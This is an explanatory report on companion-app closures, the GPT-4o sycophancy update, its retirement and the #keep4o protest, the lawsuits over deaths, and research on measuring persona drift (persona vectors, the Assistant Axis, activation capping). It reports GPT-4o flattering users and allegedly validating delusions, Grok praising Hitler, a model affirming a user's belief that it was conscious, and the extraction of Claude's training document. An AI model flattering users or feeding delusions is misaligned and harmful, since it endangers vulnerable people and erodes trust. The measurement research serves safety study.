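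That would help explain why Neuro-sama's fans could enjoy her upgrades. Her viewers have also always known that they share her with hundreds of thousands of others, so news of a larger audience would hardly hurt them. A Replika user has a private relationship and more to lose from the same news. In another supplementary study, De Freitas and colleagues found that a perceived loss of identity led to more mourning among people who had invested more in the app, as measured by their subscriptions. Most participants in Study 4 had no subscription, so long-standing subscribers might react more strongly than its averages suggest.

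### The closure of Soulmate

Some Replika users moved to Soulmate, another companion app, after the removal of erotic role-play. Futurism reports that some stayed there even after Luka restored the feature. Soulmate's developer shut the app down later in 2023, and this time users had no old version to go back to.

Jaime Banks, who studies human-machine communication at Syracuse University, asked 58 Soulmate users open-ended questions in the days before and after the closure. Most found the loss emotionally complicated and described it as a metaphorical or even literal death. Many discussed the coming closure with their companions. Most coped by recording their companion's persona so they could recreate it on another platform.

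When a companion app closed, its users disagreed about whether to recreate their companions elsewhere. Futurism describes a woman named Coyote who asked her companion, Allur, whether she should do so. The chatbot told her not to, and the day before the app closed she held a mourning ritual she had devised. Another user, Mike Hepp, asked his companion Sam a set of questions when he learned of the closure, and used them to build an imitation in a different app.

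Hepp's approach makes sense if a companion's identity lies in its personality, because its user can write a personality down. It is harder for the user to keep the model that turned the description into conversation. A VTuber performer who leaves her agency has the opposite problem, since she keeps her wit and timing but loses the character's name and face.

Banks's participants reacted to a real loss, so her study is a useful check on findings about imagined losses. It is small, and people with strong feelings about the closure were probably more willing to write about it. Even so, Syracuse iSchool reports that a few users were merely disappointed, while others were deeply distraught and turned to each other for support in online forums. Banks warned that if other people do not recognise the loss as legitimate, users "may be going through deep grief with no support".

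People who use general assistants as companions use similar methods. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes users who write instructions to preserve a companion's behaviour through model updates, or who move it to another company's chatbot. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) identifies coping with updates and loss as one of six main topics of discussion on a Reddit forum for people with AI partners.

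*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) examines how relationships with AI companions end and finds that no platform has built deliberate endings for them. A summary on OpenAI's forum, *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, reports that users who ended the relationship themselves generally felt more closure than those who had an abrupt change forced on them. The paper recommends that companies explain what is changing and whether the change is permanent, give users a chance to say goodbye, and design systems to discourage repeated attempts to resurrect an earlier version of a chatbot.

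That advice conflicts with the case for a revert option, which keeps the earlier version available, though each may suit a different situation. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which users repeatedly tried to repair a companion when they thought the change was reversible, but moved towards acceptance when they thought it was final. On this account, Replika's users in February 2023 would have been in the worst position, because they did not know which kind of change they faced.

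### Whether this is grief

De Freitas argues in his 2026 paper that bonds with AI companions are attachments in the full psychological sense, like those between children and parents or between adult partners. Psychologists recognise an attachment by four signs: people try to stay close to the other party, suffer when separated, turn to it for comfort, and feel more confident exploring the world because of it. He finds evidence of all four among users of companion apps, though he concedes that the evidence for the last is the weakest.

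Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached*, reports on a review of 12 studies. The review concluded that people can form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but that the studies had not shown true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. How involved people became varied widely.

Alcívar Ponce and colleagues reviewed studies of what happens when a companion changes or disappears. They screened 977 articles and found only 14 that met their criteria, most of them interviews, surveys or analyses of online posts. Users wrote of crying, sleeplessness and panic, and some accused developers of murder. Most of this evidence came from people's own descriptions rather than clinical diagnosis or standard psychological tests. The researchers found that distress and disruption go together but warned against concluding that one causes the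 other. They also excluded articles that were not free to read, so they may have missed relevant work.

Both reviews are right that the measurements do not yet justify the word "grief". A user who writes "I can't cope" may need urgent help or may be using a common figure of speech, and counting posts cannot show which. Nobody has yet given a large group of ordinary users proper psychological tests before and after a real update. There is better evidence that people judge a changed companion to be no longer the same, because that judgement appeared both in users' spontaneous posts and in two randomised experiments.

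The longer-term effects are mostly unknown and may not all be bad. In some of the 14 studies, people who had lost a companion avoided all other chatbots afterwards, while others gradually spent more time with humans.

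## GPT-4o: replacing the character of a general assistant

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 as the main model in ChatGPT. Wu (2026) reports in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that it stayed the default for 451 days. Replika's users had signed up for a companion, but some of GPT-4o's users grew attached to the manner of a general assistant.

By early May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness under the same name, so people who later asked the company to keep GPT-4o may have had different versions in mind.

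### The flattery update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, especially through flattery and agreement. OpenAI admitted that, besides flattering users, the new version was "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to post-training, in which OpenAI uses several reward signals to score the model's replies. For this update, the company added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, so the new signal probably favoured agreement and weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Its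 early assessment was that these changes, which had each looked good individually, may have caused the problem in combination.

OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before launch. It tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company trusted the users' reaction and released the update. By Sunday 27 April the problem was obvious. Staff changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

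This was a case of persona drift, because OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and had not announced it. The company promised to announce even subtle changes and to treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It also said that a single default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users and that it planned to offer several.

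### Removal, return and retirement

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users without warning. During the launch demonstration, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy.

Complaints soon filled ChatGPT's Reddit forum. One user, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, had relied on GPT-4o for "creative collaboration, emotional nuance, roleplay" and found GPT-5 too different to work with in the same way. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a more personal post, with 10,000 upvotes, whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

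That Sunday Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-4o would return. He wrote that people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier technology. But the mistake he admitted was suddenly removing models that people depended on in their workflows. GPT-4o came back as an option for paying subscribers only.

The restored service soon changed as well. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 with a router, software that decides which model answers. On 2 September the company announced that it could send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on 27 September that the switch could happen mid-conversation when the topic was sensitive or emotional.

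On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its "conversational style and warmth". Their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and users could now choose a base style such as Friendly and adjust the assistant's warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o because these improvements were in place and few people still used the model, and it did not mention harm.

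After the retirement, existing conversations continued with newer models. Business and education customers could use GPT-4o inside customised assistants until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI had presented two models as an answer to GPT-4o's admirers. It removed one of them, GPT-5.1, from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than a month after GPT-4o.

| Date | Change | Advance notice | Way back for users |
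|---|---|---|---|
| 24–25 April 2025 | Flattering update to GPT-4o | None | OpenAI restored the earlier version for everyone from 28 April |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o | None | GPT-4o returns within days for paying subscribers |
| September 2025 | Router can move emotional conversations to another model | OpenAI announced this use of the router on 2 September | None in the conversations affected |
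| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT | 15 days | Style settings on newer models; an older GPT-4o for developers |

The older version was available through OpenAI's API, which lets programmers build a model into their own software. Wu reports that the most recent fixed version of GPT-4o there dates from November 2024. On 17 February 2026, four days after the retirement, OpenAI removed the version that matched later ChatGPT releases. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users who tried to make their own replacements. Nobody outside OpenAI could take the last version of GPT-4o elsewhere, whereas Selen Tatsuki's fans could follow her performer to another channel within two days.

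### What the protesters wrote

The protest took its name from the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) collected 1,482 English posts with the hashtag on X from 6 to 14 August 2025, which covers the model's removal and return. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and the ten most active accounts wrote 28 per cent of them.

Two researchers read every post and marked it for ten kinds of dependence or attachment. About 27 per cent of the posts (402) showed signs of attachment, and 13 per cent (192) showed practical dependence. These figures include 93 posts that showed both. Most posts (59 per cent) fitted none of the ten categories.

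The attached users often wrote as though a particular individual had gone. One wrote of a ChatGPT companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." This is a clear case of identity discontinuity, since the app and the name were still there. Another user regretted not getting to say goodbye. One user with a practical loss had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its disappearance a "huge blow".

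The 13 per cent probably overstates how many posts were about work. Only 55 posts mentioned productivity or automation, and one mentioned relying on the model for decisions, so at least 136 of the 192 must have qualified in some other way, most likely through a category for feeling confident, validated and understood. The attachment figure also depends on what one counts. The researchers marked 489 posts as treating the model as more than a tool, but the attachment total is 402, so it evidently leaves some of those posts out.

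Lai also wanted to know why private disappointment had become a public campaign, and suspected that people objected most to losing the choice. A program searched the posts for phrases about lost choice, such as "no option" or "forced", and for the language of rights and of grief. Of the posts that mentioned lost choice, 27.7 per cent also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9 per cent of the others. The language of grief was also more common in posts that mentioned lost choice (19.3 against 13.4 per cent), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

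Of the 31 posts that described the loss of choice in the strongest terms, such as "forced" or "dictated", 16 (51.6 per cent) used the language of rights. Even if 31 different people had written them, the true share could plausibly be between about 35 and 68 per cent. Among the 41 posts that mentioned the loss of choice in plainer terms, the share was 14.6 per cent, no higher than in the rest of the sample. Lai treats the apparent jump as only suggestive.

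These results are associations between words. Everyone was reacting to the same removal, and there was no comparison group moved to GPT-5 but allowed to go back. Someone who already thinks about companies in terms of rights may be more likely to write both "forced" and "consent", whatever upset them about GPT-5. Lai also developed the hypothesis from the same posts later used to test it. In the abstract, Lai calls the loss of choice "a key catalyst", a stronger claim than the methods section allows. To test that claim, a company would have to let a random group of users keep the old model for a while and compare their complaints with everyone else's.

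The word search could also count the same post towards both lost choice and rights. Lai kept the two word lists separate, but the lost-choice list includes "removed without consent" and the rights list includes "consent". The search caught only about a tenth of the posts that human readers thought were about lost choice. Lai's figures imply that it flagged about 83 posts and left roughly 600 others about lost choice in the comparison group.

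Wu's study covers a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. Posting was heaviest around the final retirement in February. A language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts by topic and by the reasons people gave for keeping GPT-4o. About 40 per cent of the posts that were clear enough to classify gave a reason. Of these, 37 per cent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31 per cent the model's style or the quality of its replies, 29 per cent users' rights, and 28 per cent the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could be counted under two of these reasons.

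Rights and attachment were therefore both common reasons over the longer period. Rights were also the reason most likely to appear alone, which fits Lai's view that some people objected to how OpenAI had made the decision as well as to what they had lost. Only 2 per cent of the posts were mainly about moving to an alternative, but this may be weak evidence of what most users did, since people who had settled on another chatbot had less reason to post under #keep4o.

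Reactions also varied by language. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compared Japanese and English posts from the first 48 hours and found a large contrast, with some groups quickly expressing loss and others responding with protest, irony or humour. The English posts Lai studied are therefore a poor guide to how ChatGPT's users felt elsewhere.

### How many people is 0.1 per cent?

In its January notice, OpenAI wrote that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that most usage had moved to GPT-5.2. It did not specify which users it had counted.

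ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025. 0.1 per cent of them is 700,000 people, not far below the number who followed Neuro-sama on Twitch that September. ChatGPT's weekly users had risen from 500 million in about three months, so the total was probably higher still by January, which would raise the estimate.

But OpenAI was describing daily choices. If it meant 0.1 per cent of each day's users, the number is smaller, because fewer people open ChatGPT on a given day than in a given week. However, a daily count misses anyone who didn't use GPT-4o that day. If its users typically chose it two days a week, their total number was three and a half times the daily count.

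Access matters even more, because most people could not have chosen GPT-4o. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying subscribers. If, for illustration, one user in 20 paid, then 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those who had the option. On the same assumption, if OpenAI's percentage covered only paying users, it would mean about 35,000 people instead of 700,000.

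On any of these readings, few people were still selecting GPT-4o, and OpenAI could reasonably focus on the models that nearly everyone used. The percentage is much weaker evidence that few people minded losing it. Subscribers had to select an old model by hand, and since September the router could override their choice in emotional conversations, which gave some of the keenest users a reason to stop trying. A count of users also doesn't measure how much each of them lost.

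The number of protesters is no better a guide. If 700,000 people still chose GPT-4o each day, the 6,270 accounts in Wu's study amount to less than 1 per cent of them. The others may have been content to move on, or unhappy without posting about it.

### The lawsuits

Many of the protesters said that GPT-4o's warm, agreeable manner had helped them. Several families say that it contributed to a death.

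On 6 November 2025 two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, Amaurie Lacey. Four of the seven had died by suicide. As Fortune (2025) reported, the suits allege that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative".

Another lawsuit concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. It alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him. In April 2026 federal judge Seeborg allowed the case to proceed separately from the state cases, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that whether the model's design led to Adams's death was not necessarily the same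 question as whether it led to Soelberg's suicide.

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). Tech Justice Law, one of the groups behind the November suits, describes the coordinated cases as arising from GPT-4o in its *Case Update*. In August the trial judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side against OpenAI and Microsoft (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

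Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in October, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, his father said that ChatGPT had led the boy to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI that month. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that many of the states' accusations resembled those that Meta had recently settled, so the states' suits are not only about GPT-4o.

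The families' claims were still undecided on 1 December 2026. To succeed, the families will have to connect the way the model replied with what a particular person did, and some of the people involved may already have been seriously ill. Neither the lawsuits nor the press investigations that Platformer describes can show how common such harm was, though the investigations found similar behaviour. In 96,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online, the *Wall Street Journal* found dozens in which the chatbot made delusional claims to users who seemed to believe them. People are more likely to post strange conversations than dull ones, and the sample went back to May 2023, a year before GPT-4o.

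### Should a company preserve a trait that it thinks is harmful?

In May 2025 OpenAI called flattery a possible risk to users' mental health, and Wu reports that the company later presented a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" as an improvement in GPT-5. But it never announced that GPT-4o was too harmful to keep. In November 2025 a member of its technical staff wrote on X that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon.

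The protesters saw the retirement very differently. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), dated 10 February, called it a "calculated breach of trust" and accused OpenAI of breaking its promise of "plenty of notice". These users were adults who had paid for a particular helper and believed it was good for them, and most had no part in the cases that ended in court. OpenAI itself wrote in its January notice of "treating adults like adults".

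But users' affection is weak evidence that a trait is good for them. Clicks on the thumbs-up button had probably helped make GPT-4o more prone to flattery, and someone whose false belief the model confirms may be delighted with it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of OpenAI's successive models, cites a researcher who regarded the attachment itself as a safety concern, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. But if a company takes this argument so far that it treats every protest as a symptom of attachment, no user can ever show that it has made a mistake. A person's account of months of relief from anxiety is also better evidence than a click on a single reply, even though nobody knows how that person would have fared without the model.

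By offering settings for warmth and enthusiasm, OpenAI assumes that an assistant can be warm without always agreeing, just as a kind friend can still tell you that your business plan is hopeless. If people mainly loved the friendly tone, the company can keep it while training the model not to confirm delusions. But if they loved being agreed with, any setting that satisfied them would bring back that fault.

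*Empathy Is Not What Changed* rejects the popular complaint that the newer models had lost their empathy. Yet many of the protesters in Wu's study did not accept the newer models as equivalent. Both the paper and the protesters could be right, since users may have missed GPT-4o's humour, phrasing or readiness to take their side, which would not necessarily affect an empathy score.

The case for removing a trait is strongest for the behaviour alleged in the Soelberg suit, in which a chatbot confirms a disturbed person's suspicions. The possible harm is irreversible, and someone in that state is unlikely to choose a stricter setting. A company that believes its model does this should stop it, even if many other users enjoy being agreed with. The same reasoning doesn't justify removing the model's jokes, warmth or writing style, but withdrawing the whole model removes those too.

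OpenAI's conduct is hard to defend on either view. If it thought GPT-4o was dangerous, it should not have sold access to it for another six months. If the model was safe enough to sell for those six months, there was no urgent need to retire it with 15 days' notice. The router is a partial defence, since it let subscribers keep GPT-4o for stories and plans while a different model could take over the riskiest conversations. But people who had kept GPT-4o for emotional support most wanted to have those conversations with it.

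## How an assistant's character is set and how its drift is measured

A company can change an assistant's character through post-training, the system prompt or a router, and OpenAI used all three on GPT-4o's users between April and September 2025. Replies also depend on the assistant's memory of earlier conversations and the user's settings, which both differ from person to person. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a long description of how they want their models to behave, which outsiders can compare with the models' replies.

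### Statements of intended character

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which it treats as "the final authority on how we want Claude to be and to behave". Anthropic also uses it in training by having Claude models write practice conversations, write replies that fit the constitution, and rank possible replies. The company can then train later versions on the results. The previous constitution was a list of separate principles, while the new one mostly explains Anthropic's reasons and keeps fixed prohibitions for a few extreme cases, such as serious help with a biological weapon.

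One of those reasons concerns drift. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, write that teaching Claude even a narrow habit often changes the model's wider understanding of who Claude is. In their example, Claude is trained to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't help the user. The model might then learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. A company could therefore make an assistant colder while meaning only to add a precaution.

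OpenAI has published its Model Spec since 2024. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec is written mainly for people, whereas Askell and colleagues wrote primarily for Claude. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. The Spec contains a few hard rules that no user can override and many defaults that users can. The model may adapt its tone, the loosest kind of default, to the conversation without being asked, but it should change its defaults on truthfulness and objectivity only when explicitly instructed. OpenAI intends the assistant's manner to vary between users, so a difference in warmth isn't in itself a fault.

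Some revisions directly address users' attachment to the assistant. In October 2025, two months after the GPT-4o protests began, OpenAI added a section that discourages replies likely to isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant, even if they see it as a companion.

Both companies warn that their models don't always behave as described. OpenAI says the Spec usually describes behavior up to three months ahead of its current models, and admits that training can accidentally teach something that contradicts it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec. The tests are designed to cover as many of its statements as possible with few examples, so they are better suited to finding a broken rule than a slight loss of warmth.

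Outsiders also depend on the company to publish the text at all. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts that late in 2025 Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values that was not part of its system prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used it in training. For some weeks, outsiders knew about the document only because one user had extracted it. The official constitution is over 35,000 tokens (the word pieces a model reads), more than ten times the length of Opus 4.5's system prompt. It covers Anthropic's general models, and some specialised ones don't fully fit it.

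### Post-training and system prompts

A statement of character has no effect on a model until someone trains the model with it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on post-training, uses the term "character training" for the part of post-training that shapes a model's personality, values and manner. Anthropic introduced character training with Claude 3. Askell said in an interview that she writes out a trait, and the model makes up questions to which the trait is relevant, answers them, and ranks its answers by how well they show the trait. The process uses no human ratings, but researchers check closely how each trait changes the model's behaviour.

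New post-training reaches users only with a new version of the model, but new versions can come quickly. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list five changes of tone in ChatGPT's Instant models between 22 January and 28 May 2026. OpenAI made the replies more conversational in January and "more measured and grounded in tone" in February. In March it cut back caveats, and then teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…". In May it reduced the number of bullet points. Each change seems trivial, but together they could add up to a different manner. The notes give no measurements, so a user who had that impression would have no figure to check it against.

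OpenAI made the January change in the system prompt, so it required no retraining. The Grok incident of July 2025 is the best-known example of how much a few lines of instructions can change a chatbot's behavior. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on X in public. That month it began to praise Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler".

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated the code that fed instructions to Grok, and the update brought back some old instructions by mistake. They were live for 16 hours before the company turned off Grok's replies. xAI then ran experiments to find which lines caused the behavior, and blamed three. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand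 the tone of a post and reflect it. The third began, "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging".

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its core values to be engaging. Grok also reinforced hate speech that was already in a discussion. None of the three lines mentions Hitler or Jews, and an employee checking the wording might well have approved at least two of them.

This is a company's account of its own failure, based on tests of a system that outsiders could not inspect. Musk had announced a "significantly" improved Grok three days before the faulty update, so other things may have changed that week. Maginative (2025) quotes his post of 12 July, in which he said he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The two explanations are compatible, because a prompt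 can bring out a tendency that the model learned in training but may not be able to remove it.

After the incident, xAI said it would publish the new system prompt. Openness had helped in February 2025, when users found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI's chief engineer, Babuschkin, told users that the company reversed the instruction as soon as they pointed it out (Fortune, 2025). Anyone could see what was wrong with that instruction by reading it, but in July xAI itself needed experiments to work out which lines had caused the problem. Publishing a prompt therefore does not guarantee that readers will foresee its effects.

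### Routing, memory and user settings

In October 2025 OpenAI changed its router to send sensitive parts of conversations to GPT-5 Instant, which it had retrained to respond better to people in distress. The change applied to conversations that users had started in automatic mode or with another non-reasoning model. ChatGPT tells users which model is active if they ask. Since March 2026, it has also switched paying users of GPT-5.4 Thinking to a smaller model when they reach their usage limit.

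The companies have published much less about memory. OpenAI says the Model Spec describes the model, not the whole product, which also includes memory and users' custom instructions. A stored note that someone likes blunt answers could make the next reply blunter without any change to the model, so two people using the same version may meet different characters.

Users choose settings such as ChatGPT's base styles, but OpenAI decides what each one does. In January 2026 OpenAI reduced GPT-5.2's thinking time on its two quicker settings, and unintentionally reduced it on the Extended setting too. It corrected the mistake 25 days later, and the Extended label in the menu stayed the same throughout. Although thinking time isn't part of an assistant's character, the effect of a warmth setting could change in the same way.

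| Means of control | Who holds it | How fast it acts | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published statement | The company | Slowly, through later training | The text, but not how closely a model follows it |
| Post-training | The company | With each new version | A release note, if there is one, and the new replies |
| System prompt | The company; other firms can add their own in products they build | The same day | The wording, if the company publishes it |
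| Routing | The company | In the middle of a conversation | Which model is active, if the product tells them |
| Memory | The company designs it; the user's conversations fill it | Gradually | Very little, because it differs for each user |
| User settings | The user, from the company's options | At once | Their own choice, but not what the company has made it do |

### Three kinds of drift

An assistant's character can also shift without anyone intending it. During a conversation, the model stays the same and only the text it is responding to grows. Further training changes the model, sometimes in ways unrelated to the training's purpose. Between two released versions, the company may have changed the model, the prompt and the router at once, so comparing the versions' replies doesn't show which change caused a difference.

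An assistant can drift from its assigned character early in a conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues in which models drifted significantly from their instructions within as few as eight rounds. A likely reason is that the system prompt makes up a smaller share of the text as the conversation gets longer, so it has less influence on the next reply.

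Researchers can measure any of these changes by asking the model questions and scoring its answers, or by examining its internal workings.

### Persona vectors

A language model represents each token of text as a long list of numbers called activations, which change from layer to layer. In 2025 Chen and colleagues showed how to find a pattern in these numbers that corresponds to a character trait. They called the pattern a persona vector. The textbook on post-training describes the procedure, which works as follows for flattery.

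1. A researcher describes the trait in a sentence.
2. A language model writes pairs of system prompts, one intended to elicit flattery and the other to suppress it.
3. The model under study answers the same questions under both kinds of prompt.
4. The researcher records the activations at one layer and averages them over each reply, so that every reply becomes a single list of numbers.
5. The researcher averages the lists for the flattering replies, does the same for the others, and subtracts the second average from the first.

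Some researchers filter the replies before the fourth step because a prompt does not always work. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), a second model scores each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait, and the researchers keep a pair only if one reply scores at least 50 and the other scores below 50.

In symbols, the persona vector is

*v* = (1/*n*₊) Σ *a*₊ − (1/*n*₋) Σ *a*₋

where *a*₊ is the averaged activation of a reply that shows the trait, *a*₋ that of a reply that does not, and *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the numbers of replies of each kind. The vector gives a direction inside the model, from less flattery to more. To find how far a new activation *a* lies in that direction, one projects it onto the vector:

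*p* = (*a* · *v*) / ‖*v*‖

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and ‖*v*‖ is the length of the vector.

Real models use thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses two. Suppose flattering replies average (3, 1) and plain ones (1, 1). The vector is then (2, 0), with a length of 2. A new activation of (2.5, 4) has a projection of (2.5 × 2 + 4 × 0) / 2 = 2.5. Plain replies project to 1 and flattering ones to 3, so the new one is three-quarters of the way from plain to flattering. Its second number, 4, is unusual but doesn't affect the projection because it is unrelated to this trait.

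A company can take this measurement at the last token of the user's message, before the model replies. The projection predicts how strongly the reply will show the trait, so a monitor could flag the drift before the user sees it. Companies can also use the vector to find training examples likely to push the model towards flattery. Adding a multiple of the vector to the activations, a technique called steering, makes the model more flattering, and subtracting it makes the model less so.

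Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested the method on 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They classed a trait as natural if the model already scored at least 70 out of 100 for it and steering added no more than 10 points, steerable if it started below 70 and steering added at least 10, and intractable otherwise. Qwen had 24 natural traits, 28 steerable and one intractable. The OpenAI model had 29 natural traits but only 18 steerable, which suggests that its post-training had fixed more of its traits, whether present or absent.

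Steering produced some of its largest increases in exaggeration, invented facts and flattery, which the models normally showed little of. Patience, empathy and other qualities that users might miss were mostly present without steering. Zeng and colleagues only tested increases in traits, and a model that scores near the maximum for empathy has little room to gain. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether the same vector would detect drift towards less empathy, which is closer to what Replika's users complained about in 2023.

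Other studies found similar unevenness. *PERSONA* (2026) built ten vectors, one for each end of five personality dimensions. According to the textbook, the measured trait rose almost exactly in proportion to steering strength for nine of the ten. But steering could hardly make already dependable models more dependable, and it was very hard to make them self-interested. Very strong steering can also make a model less capable or its replies incoherent.

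Language models assign the scores, which is a further weakness. Zeng and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b as their judge, so it graded its own replies as well as Qwen's. They compared it with a second judge on three traits and found similar patterns, but did not check the other 50.

A single direction is a simplification too. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes the vectors as a useful summary rather than a complete account of how a model produces a trait. Comparing versions of a model needs extra care because training can change the scale of the activations, so a projection of 2.5 may mean something different in the next version. The biggest obstacle for outsiders is that they can read the activations of open models but not those of ChatGPT or Claude.

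### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that would show how far a model had moved from its usual assistant character as a whole, rather than in a single trait such as flattery. They had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost. Each model wrote 1,200 replies per role to the same set of questions. The researchers discarded replies that did not fit the role and averaged the activations of the rest to get a vector for each role.

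They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The main direction was much the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters lay at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The model's ordinary replies as an assistant were very close to the second end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis by a subtraction like the one for persona vectors:

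axis = (average activation of ordinary assistant replies) − (average of the role vectors)

To study drift, researchers had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the assistant end of the axis when they helped with code or writing. They drifted away when the simulated user discussed emotional problems as if in therapy, or talked philosophically about AI and self-awareness. The user's latest message explained between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the change from the previous reply. This suggests that the drift is more a response to what the user is talking about than a gradual change over the conversation.

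Models were more likely to answer a harmful question after moving away from the assistant end, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The role they had moved to also mattered a lot. The demon gave more harmful answers than the angel, although the two roles are about equally far from the assistant.

In one conversation, the simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and said family members were worried. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." When the researchers replayed the same messages with a technique called activation capping, Qwen answered cautiously and did not feed the delusion.

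Activation capping stops the model from moving too far from the assistant end. If *h* is the current activation, *v* the axis (scaled to a length of 1) and τ the lowest permitted projection, the rule is

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(*h* · *v* − τ, 0)

Suppose τ is 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the projection has fallen to 3, the minimum is −2, so the rule adds 2*v* and brings the projection back to 5. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent in tests on Qwen and Llama with prompts designed to make the model adopt a harmful persona. It did not lower the models' overall performance on four tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence.

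The work is limited because none of the three models was among the most advanced and language models played the users. The axis also measures only how much a model resembles an assistant in general, so a new version could be funnier, blunter or more flattering than the last without moving along it. GPT-4o's admirers would probably have disliked capping too, since many of them valued emotional conversations, which cause the most drift. The capped replies might be safer but still seem to come from someone else.

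### Long sessions with newer models

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied drift in real work with newer models. They collected 57 long programming sessions from volunteers who had used Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and used one with 1,242 user turns to compare 23 models from ten organisations. They copied the session at different points, asked the model an unrelated question in each copy, and discarded the copy so that the question could not influence the rest of the session. As a control, they asked the same question after filler text of the same length.

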